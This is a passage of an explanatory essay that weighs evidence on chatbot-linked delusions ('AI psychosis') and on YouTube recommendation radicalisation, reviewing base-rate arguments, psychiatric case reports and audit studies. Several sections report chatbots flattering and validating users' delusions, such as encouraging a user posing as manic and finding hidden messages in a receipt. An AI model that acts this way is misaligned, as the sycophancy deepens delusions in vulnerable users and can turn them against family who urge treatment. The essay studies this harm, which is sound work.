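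Her third stage explains why early studies tend to be weak. Researchers first treat the technology as a single thing and its users as a single group, and ask whether radio makes children anxious or smartphones make teenagers depressed. They may find that heavy users are unhappier, but that can't show whether the use made them unhappy or unhappy people use it more. They only later ask which children are affected, by which content, and which way the causation runs. When a new technology appears, they go back to the crude question. The harm can go beyond wasted research. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in restrictions on comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

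Orben offers little reassurance to people who cite past panics as a reason to relax. She expects some technology to prove harmful sooner or later, and worries that by the time the harm is proven, society will depend on the technology too heavily to change it. Studies too crude to establish harm usually can't rule it out either. She wants researchers to study particular uses in particular groups from the start, and suggests that governments act early on incomplete evidence, then monitor the results and correct their mistakes.

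By August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had doubted the whole concept of "AI psychosis" on a podcast and called it the moral panic over social media "updated for AI", according to *White House AI czar David Sacks says 'AI psychosis' is similar to ...* (2025).

### One person in 444

Andy Masley, who calls himself a critic of AI, had made the case with numbers two months earlier. Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, started from estimates that 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder. He also found a study in which 25–39% of patients with schizophrenia, and 15–22% of those with mania or bipolar disorder, had religious delusions. Taking the top of each range:

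24 million × 0.39 + 40 million × 0.22 ≈ 18 million people.

In a world of 8 billion, that is about 1 person in 444. A billion people used chatbots every week, so if those users were typical, about 2.25 million of them were prone to religious delusions. Masley compared this with 10,000 people who believed that a chatbot was God, a figure he assumed from press reports of "thousands" or "tens of thousands". That is 1 in 100,000 weekly users, and less than half a percent of those he estimated were prone to such delusions.

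He also attributed the surge in reports in April and May 2025 to ChatGPT's growth. Its weekly users had doubled at around that time, and any group of deluded users would have doubled with them.

Masley called his figures very rough. Using the bottom of each range lowers the 2.25 million to 1.5 million, which barely changes the argument. The 10,000 figure is a bigger problem. A commenter in *LLM-induced craziness and base rates*, a forum discussion of the essay, objected that choosing this number "basically assumes the conclusion that it's unimportant." People talk to chatbots about what matters to them, and a delusion matters a great deal to the person who has it, so chatbots may have been validating the delusions of all 2.25 million. The commenter expected the true number to be small but pointed out that nobody knew it.

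Even an exact count would not show whether chatbots cause delusional episodes. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 10% of the 2.25 million, or 225,000 people, would have a delusional episode in a given year without any chatbot. If chatbots have no effect, 10,000 of those people might still easily build their delusion around a chatbot, as earlier patients did with the radio. If chatbots instead raise the risk from 10% to 10.4%, there will be 234,000 episodes, and chatbots will have caused 9,000 of them. Masley's billion users, his 1 in 444 and his 10,000 believers are the same in both cases.

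To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to compare people prone to delusions who use chatbots with similar people who don't, and see which group gets worse. Finding similar people is hard, since someone who has stopped sleeping and withdrawn from friends may start talking to a chatbot all night because an episode has already begun. Attempts to measure how often chatbot-related delusions occur came after Masley's essay, but a rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

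The doubling of users doesn't support his argument either, because a product that harmed a fixed share of its users would also have twice as many victims if its users doubled. OpenAI also released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, so growth is not the only possible explanation for the reports.

Masley's claim that many of these people were already vulnerable has better support. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about people close to them, and describes the results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. Of 60 apparent cases, 19 involved someone with an earlier psychotic illness and 19 someone with another risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Another 16 people had picked up strange ideas but didn't seem psychotic. The other six seemed to have become psychotic with no known risk factor. These histories are second-hand,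 and a friend may not know about a previous breakdown.

They also don't show that the chatbots had no effect on the vulnerable people. Alexander writes that chatbots "can bring latent crackpottery into the open." One of his relatives believes that quantum mechanics can repair the theory of evolution. The relative had apparently dropped the subject for years, then took it up again with the help of chatbots. He already held the belief, as Masley would expect, but the chatbots made it much easier to pursue.

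Some of the reported cases may fall outside Masley's 1 in 444. One commenter on *Folie à Machine*, an essay about chatbots and belief, had looked at the numbers and doubted that the problem was large, but he admitted that the usual examples "really aren't the kind of patients" he would expect to see in a clinic. If so, the number of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder is the wrong starting point for estimating how many are at risk.

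### Messages from God on YouTube

Masley asks readers to imagine a report that thousands of YouTube users believe God is speaking to them through YouTube's recommended videos. This wouldn't surprise him, and he would think it silly to ask what YouTube was doing to prevent it. His other example is Monster Energy, which has sold about 22 billion cans. One woman developed a religious delusion about the cans, and Masley can't see what the company should have done differently.

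The comparison is a good argument against the view that a delusion about a product must be the product's fault, but it works less well for a product that can answer. A man who sees a divine message in a list of cooking videos has to supply the message himself, and the next video won't confirm it. If he asks a chatbot whether God has chosen him, it may say yes and give reasons. The commenter who challenged Masley's figure of 10,000 also warned that when such a man's family begs him to see a doctor, he can ask the chatbot about that too, and it may persuade him to ignore them.

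Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, accepts much of Masley's premise. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, he described 12 patients hospitalized with severe psychotic symptoms after obsessive chatbot use. Many had risk factors such as mental illness or drug use. "A.I. isn't causing psychosis," he said, but he thought it was making episodes faster and more severe. Television and radio have also figured in people's delusions, but in his view a chatbot differs because it is available at all hours and "tells you exactly what you want to hear." Sakata has no comparison group either, and a hospital psychiatrist seldom meets people who talked to a chatbot and were fine.

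Masley would have a harder time explaining differences between chatbots. If chatbots only revealed illnesses their users already had, the choice of chatbot shouldn't matter much. Yet The Observer concluded in a 2026 investigation that some, including xAI's Grok, appear far more likely than others to push vulnerable users into crisis. Some of that difference could arise because vulnerable people prefer certain chatbots, so a fair test would give every chatbot the same conversations.

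Masley found that ChatGPT would endorse a conspiracy theory only after he pushed it hard. He thought that anyone who put in that much effort and still took the answer as authoritative was already detached from reality. But he was testing it on purpose, in a sound state of mind. Someone who has talked to it for weeks about a private revelation may have pushed it just as far without meaning to.

### The adult's choice

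Apart from his arithmetic, Masley objects to safeguards because he wants companies to treat him as an adult. He thinks a chatbot should play God if he asks it to. YouTube has a 20-minute video that repeatedly tells the listener they are a god. Masley watches such videos with friends as a joke and would resent YouTube for removing them. He writes that people who become delusional deserve treatment and support, but that they shouldn't determine what everyone else may do.

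Many users want this freedom. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and that the company then brought it back. One user complained of having lost their "only friend". This supports Masley's point about demand, but it also suggests how dependent some of those users had become.

Sakata replies that people can be protected without a ban. Cigarettes don't give every smoker lung cancer, but they raise the risk, and cars have seat belts although most journeys end safely. Safeguards differ in how much they restrict users. A chatbot that refused to discuss religion would restrict millions of people for the sake of a few. Masley would lose very little if a chatbot played God on request but wouldn't tell a frightened man that he really was God. The two users may be hard to tell apart, though, since both may type the same words. Adult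 choice is also a weaker defence when illness impairs a person's judgement, and weaker still if the chatbot agrees because of how the company trained it and the user never asked for agreement.

### Blame after a suicide

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* applies the argument from earlier panics to the lawsuits against chatbot makers. People look for something to blame after a suicide, and over the years they have blamed cyberbullying, social media, Amazon and now AI. Yet psychiatrists often can't predict suicide even in their own patients. In one review, about half of the people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the week or month before. The article concludes that nobody can be confident a person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently.

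This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a headline that names one cause, but it also prevents anyone from saying that the chatbot made no difference. Doctors can't predict which smokers will get lung cancer, either, but they know that smoking contributes to it. Techdirt itself acknowledges that a chatbot can make a crisis worse by validating a person's hopelessness. One reader suggested setting aside what caused a death, which can't be known, and asking whether the company had taken reasonable precautions.

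A later article, Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, points out that people named in the lawsuits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot, but those signs don't show what effect the chatbot's messages then had. The article also cites a survey in which one in eight young people had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and more than 90% of those found it helpful. If companies respond to lawsuits by making their chatbots refuse such conversations, some of these users will lose help they value. But "helpful" is an uncertain measure, because a person whose delusion a chatbot has just confirmed might give the same answer.

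## The view that averages hide the few who are ill

Tufekci worried about YouTube's effect on its audience, and Masley doubts that chatbots have much effect on theirs. A third group, many of them psychiatrists, thinks both are looking at the wrong quantity, because a technology can leave the average user unchanged and still seriously harm a small number of people. This group agrees with Masley that such cases are rare and that most of the people affected were already vulnerable. But if a vulnerable person would have stayed well without the chatbot, the chatbot has harmed them, even if it affects few others.

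### One in 10,000

From a survey of his readers, Scott Alexander estimated that AI psychosis affects about 1 person in 10,000 each year. His stricter definition, which counts only people who became fully psychotic with no known risk factor, gives 1 in 100,000. Researchers have run experiments on YouTube's recommendations with about 9,000 participants. If an experiment of that size gave everyone a chatbot for a whole year, the expected number of cases on the looser definition would be

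9,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.9.

The chance of seeing no case would be (1 − 1/10,000)^9,000, or about 41%. On the strict definition, researchers would need eleven such experiments to expect a single case. Most experiments also last much less than a year, and some participants have to go into a comparison group.

One case would prove little anyway, because some people become psychotic without chatbots. Suppose that 3 people in 10,000 would become psychotic in a year without chatbots, and that chatbots raise the number to 4 in 10,000. An experiment would need to follow about 550,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

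Questionnaires have the same problem. If a chatbot raises one user's score in 10,000 by 80 points on a 100-point scale of false belief and has no effect on anyone else, the average rises by 0.008 points. In a study with 9,000 participants in two equal groups, and answers that typically vary by 20 points from person to person, chance would produce differences between the groups about fifty times larger.

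Yet 1 in 10,000 of the billion weekly users is 100,000 people a year. Alexander's looser figure includes people who were already psychotic and people who never became so, so this is not an estimate of how many people chatbots have made ill. Still, a harm could be that large without any ordinary experiment detecting it.

### The few who see the most

Misinformation researchers have made a similar point about averages. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence on false and extremist content and concluded that ordinary people see much less of it than the public debate suggests. Before the 2016 election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook but made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. David Rothschild, a Microsoft Research economist who co-wrote the review, said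 in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

A small minority of users, however, sees a great deal of extremist or dubious content. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels, about 59 times as much per person as other users. On Twitter, around the 2016 election, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, about 400 times as much per person as the rest. An average over all users describes neither the heavy consumers nor everyone else. Budak and colleagues add that the effects of a message on people's attitudes tend to fade quickly, so they are more likely to build up in people who see such messages constantly. They want platforms and researchers to measure exposure in the "tails"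 of the distribution, among the few heaviest consumers. They also want platforms held accountable for the tools that let extremists reach these people and make money from them.

The review supports the psychiatrists' way of counting more than their conclusion. The heavy consumers it describes mostly had strong motives to look for extreme material, as Munger and Phillips would expect, and nothing in the figures suggests that they were ill. Budak and colleagues expressly excluded harm to mental health from their review. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and they expect exposure to be higher elsewhere. Other researchers are more worried about the general public. According to Scientific American, a commentary in the same issue of Nature called misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

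Alexander also points out that psychiatrists do not count widely shared beliefs as delusions. A feed that persuades a thousand people of QAnon therefore adds nothing to the number of people with delusions, while a chatbot that leads a thousand people to a thousand different private beliefs could add a thousand. He asks whether this is a meaningful difference or "an accounting convention". If researchers count only cases of psychosis, feeds will look safer than chatbots partly because the definition excludes shared beliefs.

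### Østergaard's warning

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. ChatGPT had been released less than a year earlier. A conversation with a chatbot feels like one with a real person, but few users understand how the software works, which leaves plenty of room for suspicion. In one of his imagined cases, a patient stayed up all night with a chatbot and then emailed Al Gore a plan to save the planet. Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that the warning sounded speculative at the time.

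Two years later, relatives of chatbot users were writing to Østergaard and newspapers were reporting cases. By then he mainly suspected sycophancy, in which a user mentions a slightly unusual idea, the chatbot confirms it, and the user comes back with a bolder version. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" that chatbots were a cause, but he called his opinion "quite uninteresting" until researchers had tested it. His group then found 38 apparent cases of harm in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, and by 2026 he thought enough was known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he still said causation was difficult to prove. He also complained that governments had taken 20 years to begin regulating social media and were repeating the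 mistake.

Østergaard thinks mania may need a separate explanation. People in a manic state have abnormally high mood and energy, sleep little and take risks, and some also have delusions. Østergaard (2025), in *Chatbots and delusions*, proposed that a chatbot could make mania worse in four ways: reinforcing the person's elation, keeping pace with their racing thoughts, encouraging sexual impulsiveness and keeping them awake. He tested this by posing as a man with at least mild mania. ChatGPT, which could have kept replying all night, praised him, helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress he had met at a family dinner, and produced a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. When he dropped the act and asked whether it could see the problem, it described the danger accurately, which made him wonder whether chatbots could run such a check on their own conversations.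 This was a single conversation, and Østergaard admits he had set out to prove a point.

### Excitement and lost sleep

Alexander's theory begins with sleep. Most people who miss a night's sleep are more tired the next day, so they sleep and recover. He suggests that in a few people, including many with bipolar disorder, this reaction eventually reverses. For example, someone might stay up for several nights to finish a report. At first they are exhausted, then they feel better than normal, and in the end they can't sleep even if they want to. Lack of sleep is therefore both a symptom and a cause of mania.

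He suspects that delusions can reinforce themselves in the same way. A man begins to believe that he is the Messiah, and the excitement keeps him awake. Lack of sleep muddles his thinking, so he finds the belief more convincing, which makes the next night worse. The chatbot could contribute quite little, since it only has to persuade him of something a little stranger than what he believed before.

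A toy calculation shows how the same small push could affect two people very differently. Suppose each night's disturbance is a fixed multiple of the previous night's, so that it fades if the multiple is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For most people the multiple is 0.5. If late conversations with a chatbot raise it to 0.6, a disturbance still falls to 3% of its original size within a week. For one vulnerable person the multiple is 0.95, so without the chatbot a disturbance shrinks to about a fifth of its original size in a month. Adding the same 0.1 raises the multiple to 1.05, and after a month the disturbance is more than four times its original size.

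The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such a loop in chatbot users. Alexander offers his theory as "the best I can do", but it fits the diathesis-stress model, a common view in psychiatry that people become ill when stress acts on an existing vulnerability. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists disturbed sleep and social withdrawal among the stresses that chatbots may add. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Stevie Chancellor similarly says that AI can set off the decline but doesn't create the biological tendency to delusions.

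### Nobody to object

Other people often interrupt a delusion before it gets far. If a man tells his friends that he has found a code in the stock market, they argue with him or change the subject. Alexander thinks this matters a great deal, because most people don't understand the world in enough detail to check ideas for themselves. They believe what the people around them believe, or what a respectable source tells them. In the early 1990s, a hoax on Russian television claimed that Lenin had turned into a mushroom, and many viewers believed it because they were used to television that was at least serious. Alexander suspects that some users trust chatbots in the same way. If a drinking companion calls them a genius, they may know it's a joke, but they may take the same compliment seriously from a computer.

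Psychiatrists already know of a condition, called folie à deux or shared delusion, in which one person gradually adopts the delusion of someone with a psychotic illness. The two typically live together, and the second person rarely talks to anyone else. Separating them is usually enough to cure the second person. Alexander thinks that people who adopt a delusion this way do so by a fairly normal process, trusting the only company they have, so he would expect fewer of them to have hallucinations or disordered speech.

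*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots. The senior author, Matthew Nour, is a psychiatrist who also works for Microsoft AI, and he and a colleague have seen similar cases in British clinics. In the paper's account, a user tells the chatbot about a suspicion. The chatbot tends to support it, both because of its training and because it adapts to what is already in the conversation. The user, like most people, gives extra weight to information that agrees with what they already think. They become more confident and more attached to the chatbot, and spend less time with people who might disagree. Their next message expresses the suspicion more strongly, and the chatbot bases its next reply partly on that message.

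*Technological folie à deux* tested part of this in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played a user with a higher or lower level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Every conversation began with the user worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia on either side led to more on the other. Because a language model played the user, the experiment shows that paranoia can escalate between two copies of a language model, but not how a worried employee would respond.

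The loop could operate in anyone, but Dohnány and colleagues expect it to be stronger in some people. Those with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so one validating reply may do more to convince them. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then have fewer conversations with anyone who could tell them they are wrong.

### Three features of the chatbot

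*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a psychiatric review published in June, proposes that three features of chatbots combine to produce an "amplification spiral".

Linguistic alignment means a chatbot copies the user's words and sentence patterns. In one study of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards the model's style more gradually. A model can also pick up associations the user never intended. When researchers gave GPT-4o a sentence about a man who likes yellow and asked it to fill in his job, it chose school bus driver.

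Hyperpersonalized generation, the second feature, means that the chatbot builds new material from the user's own history and ideas. According to press reports, one man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages, and its reply listed supposed references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Sycophancy, the third feature, would have been enough to make ChatGPT agree that the receipt was suspicious, but producing the list took hyperpersonalized generation. The chatbot can also continue indefinitely, whereas a friend gets tired or annoyed. One man with no previous mental illness reportedly spent more than 300 hours in such conversations.

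Augustin and colleagues accept folie à deux only as a metaphor. In folie à deux, a dominant partner passes on an existing delusion to a second person. A chatbot has no delusion to pass on, and the user usually supplies the first idea. Separation, which cures the second person in folie à deux, might therefore work less well with a chatbot, although Augustin and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They also distinguish cases where a chatbot amplifies an existing illness from those where it seems to start one in a healthy person. The second kind may have more in common with joining a cult than with schizophrenia.

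Researchers have some evidence for each of the three features, but nobody has shown that together they produce delusions. The features also can't explain why so few people are affected, since every user encounters them. Augustin and colleagues look for that explanation in differences between users, such as lost sleep, drug use, isolation or a family history of psychosis.

### A claim that is hard to refute

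Critics can reply that a harm too rare for experiments to detect is easy to assert and almost impossible to disprove. Supporters of this view can dismiss an experiment that finds nothing as too small, and if most users report that a chatbot helped them, they can say the average hides the victims. Someone could defend Masley's energy drink theory in the same way. The psychiatrists concede much of this. Augustin and colleagues write that no reported case has established causation, and that nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively and stay well.

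Averages can also hide people whom the technology protects. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning, calms down and goes to sleep may have avoided an episode, but no newspaper will report it. So even a complete list of harmed users would not show the net effect.

The psychiatrists' best reply is that medicine has long faced this problem with drugs. A trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that occurs once in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting evidence after the drug goes on sale. Dohnány and colleagues propose letting users, teachers and therapists report suspected harm from chatbots through a system modelled on Britain's "yellow card" scheme for drugs. Such reports can reveal a new problem but can't show how common it is, and a burst of press coverage may prompt more reports even if harm hasn't increased.

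Researchers can study fewer people if they start with those who are already ill. In the earlier example, chatbots raised the yearly risk of psychosis from 3 in 10,000 to 4, and an experiment needed 1.1 million people to detect the increase. Suppose researchers instead compare patients having a first episode of psychosis with similar healthy people, of whom 20% use chatbots heavily. If heavy use raises the risk by the same third, 25% of the patients should be heavy users. About 1,100 patients and 1,100 healthy people would give the same 80% chance of detecting this difference. Large hospital systems have enough patients for such a study. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that a search of the records of 215,712 people found 28 cases linked to chatbot use.

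Here too, heavy chatbot use may result from the illness. Researchers would have to find out how much each patient used chatbots before the first symptoms, preferably from chat logs, since memories are unreliable. If patients had used chatbots no more than similar healthy people before then, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

Experiments can also test the individual steps, which should be far more common than psychosis. Østergaard wants researchers to measure how volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity change as they talk to chatbots. A few hundred people might be enough to find out whether a flattering chatbot makes users surer of their beliefs or keeps them up later than a neutral one does. If it did neither, it would be unclear how Alexander's loop could start.

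Doctors investigating a drug also ask whether the symptoms return when the patient takes it again. Augustin and colleagues cite a patient whose delusions came back after she resumed using a chatbot. But she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic medication, so we can't tell which change caused the relapse.

Østergaard wants action before all this evidence is in. He wants psychiatric services to warn patients with psychotic or bipolar disorders, and people with a family history of severe mental illness, to be very careful with chatbots. He also wants governments to require psychological safety tests before a chatbot goes on the market. The warning would not affect other users, so even weak evidence may justify it. Compulsory tests could change the product for everyone, so the case for them depends much more on how many people chatbots harm.

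## Do recommendations move viewers to more extreme material?

The case against feeds begins with the claim that people who follow recommendations end up with more extreme videos than they would have chosen themselves. Outsiders can partly test this claim. Nearly all the tests concern YouTube, and most measure political extremism. Some researchers had programs or volunteers follow recommendations, while others recorded what people watched in their own time. For several years the two kinds of study seemed to contradict each other, mainly because each left out something the other measured.

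### Commenters who moved to harsher channels

YouTube shows who commented on a video but not who watched it, so an early study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2019), relied on 72 million comments from 349 channels. The researchers classified 281 of the channels as alt-right, alt-lite or part of the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects. The other 68 belonged to well-known media outlets and served as a comparison.

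The team identified people who had commented only on the two milder groups in a given year, then checked whether they later commented on alt-right videos. Of those it identified for 2017 and could still trace afterwards, about 12% had done so, more than 60,000 people. That is about 5% of all 1.25 million people identified for that year. People who had commented only on media channels were roughly half as likely to go on to leave one or two comments on alt-right videos, and much less likely to leave more. Working backwards from 2018, the team found that about 40% of alt-right commenters had once commented only on the milder groups. The share who had once commented only on media channels never exceeded 6%.

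Comments record only a small part of viewing. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, pointed out that Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only ten thousand comments. They also objected that people comment to provoke as well as to agree, and that Horta Ribeiro's study ignored anyone who moved to the left. The point about provocation seems weak, because Horta Ribeiro's team had read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticised the video. But a committed viewer looking for stronger material would leave the same pattern of comments as a convert, as Munger and Phillips's argument implies.

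To test whether recommendations could have led people along this route, the team collected more than two million of them between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who clicks at random for five steps. Starting from an alt-lite channel, this user reached an alt-right channel in about 1 in 25 attempts when following suggested channels and roughly 1 in 2,000 when following suggested videos. Even the video rate is probably too high, because that simulation left out recommendations to channels outside the study, which made up more than three-quarters of the total.

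In the summer of 2019, viewers' migration to alt-right videos was thus much easier to find than recommendations that could explain it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this, because YouTube might have recommended alt-right videos more widely in earlier years.

### A viewer with no history

Ledwich, an Australian software engineer, and Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley, classified 816 political channels, most with more than ten thousand subscribers, and recorded which videos YouTube recommended beside each channel's videos. They concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content and favours mainstream media and cable news. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Ledwich also criticised the New York Times for spreading what he called "the myth of YouTube algorithmic radicalization".

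Ledwich and Zaitsev's crawler had no watch history, so it recorded what YouTube recommends to a new user. Arvind Narayanan argued in Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization* that this made the whole design unsound, because the accusation had always been about a system that learns from the viewer. sanchom was milder in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, and thought the data valuable as a description of a new user's experience but wished that Ledwich and Zaitsev had limited their conclusions to that.

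Ledwich and Zaitsev anticipated the objection and replied that it would be odd for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to logged-in users. But the same criteria can produce different recommendations for different people, because the criteria include a person's viewing history.

Guillaume Chaslot's program had no viewing history either, but this flaw weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. Even if YouTube doesn't recommend white nationalists to a viewer with no history, it might still recommend them to a man who has just watched fifty alt-lite videos.

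### What people watched at home

In the University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues analysed the browsing records of more than 300,000 people from 2016 to 2019, rather than using simulated viewers. Their main test compared what people consumed on YouTube with what they consumed on the rest of the web. If YouTube's algorithm were driving people towards radical politics, they should consume more of it on YouTube. People's tastes on and off YouTube matched closely. On average, their viewing also did not become more radical over the months or during a long session. Between 36% and 41% of visits to far-right and "anti-woke" videos came from outside YouTube, for example through a link on another site.

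These records are valuable because they cover the years when the worst stories about YouTube took place. But people's tastes on and off the site could match for more than one reason. A viewer who discovers a white nationalist through a recommendation and then starts reading that person's website would also show the same tastes in both places. The records also include only the pages people opened, not the recommendations they ignored.

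From July to December 2020, Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record the YouTube pages that 1,181 Americans opened, including the recommendations beside each video. Only 6.1% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched something from an "alternative" channel, a milder category that resembles the "anti-woke" one. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of views of extremist videos. The heaviest viewers also tended to have given hostile answers about women in a survey two years earlier.

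YouTube very rarely recommended these channels beside an ordinary video. Beside an extremist video, however, 41% of the recommendations were for other extremist videos, so viewers who reached one by any route were offered many more.

Chen and colleagues also counted what they called rabbit holes, although their definition is closer to a single step on a radicalisation pathway. A participant had to follow a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video from a milder type of channel, and could not subscribe to that channel or to any other of its type. The count shrinks as the conditions accumulate:

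| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is a small share, but 3% of American adults would be more than seven million people in less than six months. For many of them, this may have been a single click on one video, and only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel this way.

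Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. The extension worked in only two desktop browsers, so it missed everything people watched on their phones. The definition also leaves out anyone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed, because by 2020 that person would look like a subscriber who had sought the channel out.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, tried to study people while their views were changing. They combined a year of viewing records with surveys in August 2021 and August 2022 that asked how far participants would support lawbreaking or violence on behalf of their views. They compared 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with 286 whose answers had stayed about the same. Over the year, the 52 watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more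 language of grievance.

That gap narrowed over time, whereas on a radicalisation pathway it should widen. Anger in the videos that the 52 watched fell by 31% between the first quarter and the last, and grievance fell by 20%, while anger in the other group's viewing rose by 11%. Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that audiences mostly follow the channels' lead, although in the more extreme group viewers' appetite for anger also seemed to influence what channels made.

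I would not put much weight on either finding.

The study recorded no recommendations, and 52 people is a small group. The researchers compared the groups by drawing many thousands of videos from the same few hundred histories, which makes even tiny differences statistically significant. They also scored each person by the larger of two changes in their answers, so random variation alone would have put some people in the "more extreme" group.

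### Accounts trained to have opinions

Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, again used automated viewers, but gave them viewing histories. More than 100,000 bots each watched 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds per video, then recorded the YouTube homepage and followed a trail of "up next" videos from a fixed starting point. The bots had no Google accounts, but YouTube can recognise a browser through its cookies and personalise its recommendations.

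To place a video on the political scale, the team looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many prominent liberals (L) and conservatives (C) they followed:

slant = (C − L) / (C + L).

If those users followed 30 conservatives and 10 liberals, the video scores (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5, which counts as centre-right. A score of 1 means they followed only conservatives.

YouTube recommended videos that matched the politics each bot had been trained on, both on the homepage and as the bot followed recommendations from one video to the next, and the recommendations became increasingly radical. The effect was stronger on the right. Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm* reports that following recommendations made right-leaning bots more likely to be shown videos that matched their politics, but not left-leaning bots. Haroon and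 colleagues also re-examined the earlier audits. They found that 16% of the routes in Ledwich and Zaitsev's data led from moderate channels to extreme ones, and that more of these routes led to the left than to the right.

This is the best evidence from an audit that the system itself moves viewers to more extreme material, because no person chose any videos after the training ended. But the training was artificial, since few people watch 100 political videos from one side in a row. The slant score also depends on who shares a video, so a dull speech shared only by conservatives could score higher than a vicious one with a mixed audience.

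### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, warn that bots can end up with a far more extreme diet than any real user. They also make a more basic complaint. To find out how much a recommender contributes, researchers need to compare the same viewer under two conditions, and neither ordinary audits nor browsing records allow that. Their method works as follows:

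1. The researchers take 120 consecutive videos from a real person's viewing history, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.
2. Four bots, each logged in to an account, watch the first 60 videos in the original order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three stop imitating the person and follow a rule for 60 videos. One always plays the top "up next" video, one picks at random from the 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
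5. The researchers score how partisan each bot's second 60 videos were, and subtract the rule-following bot's score from the control's.

If the control's videos average 0.15 on a scale where zero is neutral, and the "up next" bot's average 0.10, the researchers attribute the difference of 0.05 to the person's own preference. A negative difference would mean that the recommendations were more partisan than the person.

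They did this for 125 people, usually more than once, for a total of 1,304 runs. Only about 1% of their original sample had far-right histories, but they chose 93 such people so that averaging would not hide the rare heavy viewers. All three rules led to less partisan viewing than the real person's. The gap was small for centrists and largest for those who watched the most far-right material.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, and longer still if the bot had watched 120 videos rather than 30 before the switch.

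The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that YouTube was pulling committed viewers further to the right in 2021 and 2022. They are less informative about what those viewers would have watched without a recommender, because the real person had used YouTube with recommendations on. Suppose three of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far-right, and the person always clicks on one of those three. A bot that picks at random gets a far-right video one time in ten. Subtracting one rate from the other treats the whole difference as the person's preference, although he might never have found those videos if YouTube hadn't offered them.

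A bot also can't be persuaded of anything. If earlier recommendations had changed the person's tastes, as Russell feared, the history that the control bot replays would already reflect that change, and the method would count it as the person's preference.

### Narrower but no more extreme

In the autumn of 2020, Brown and colleagues asked 1,639 Americans to log in to their own YouTube accounts, start from an assigned video and click through the recommendations. Some clicked on whatever interested them most. Others followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the second video on the list. YouTube had every participant's viewing history, but the tastes of those following a rule could not affect which video they clicked next.

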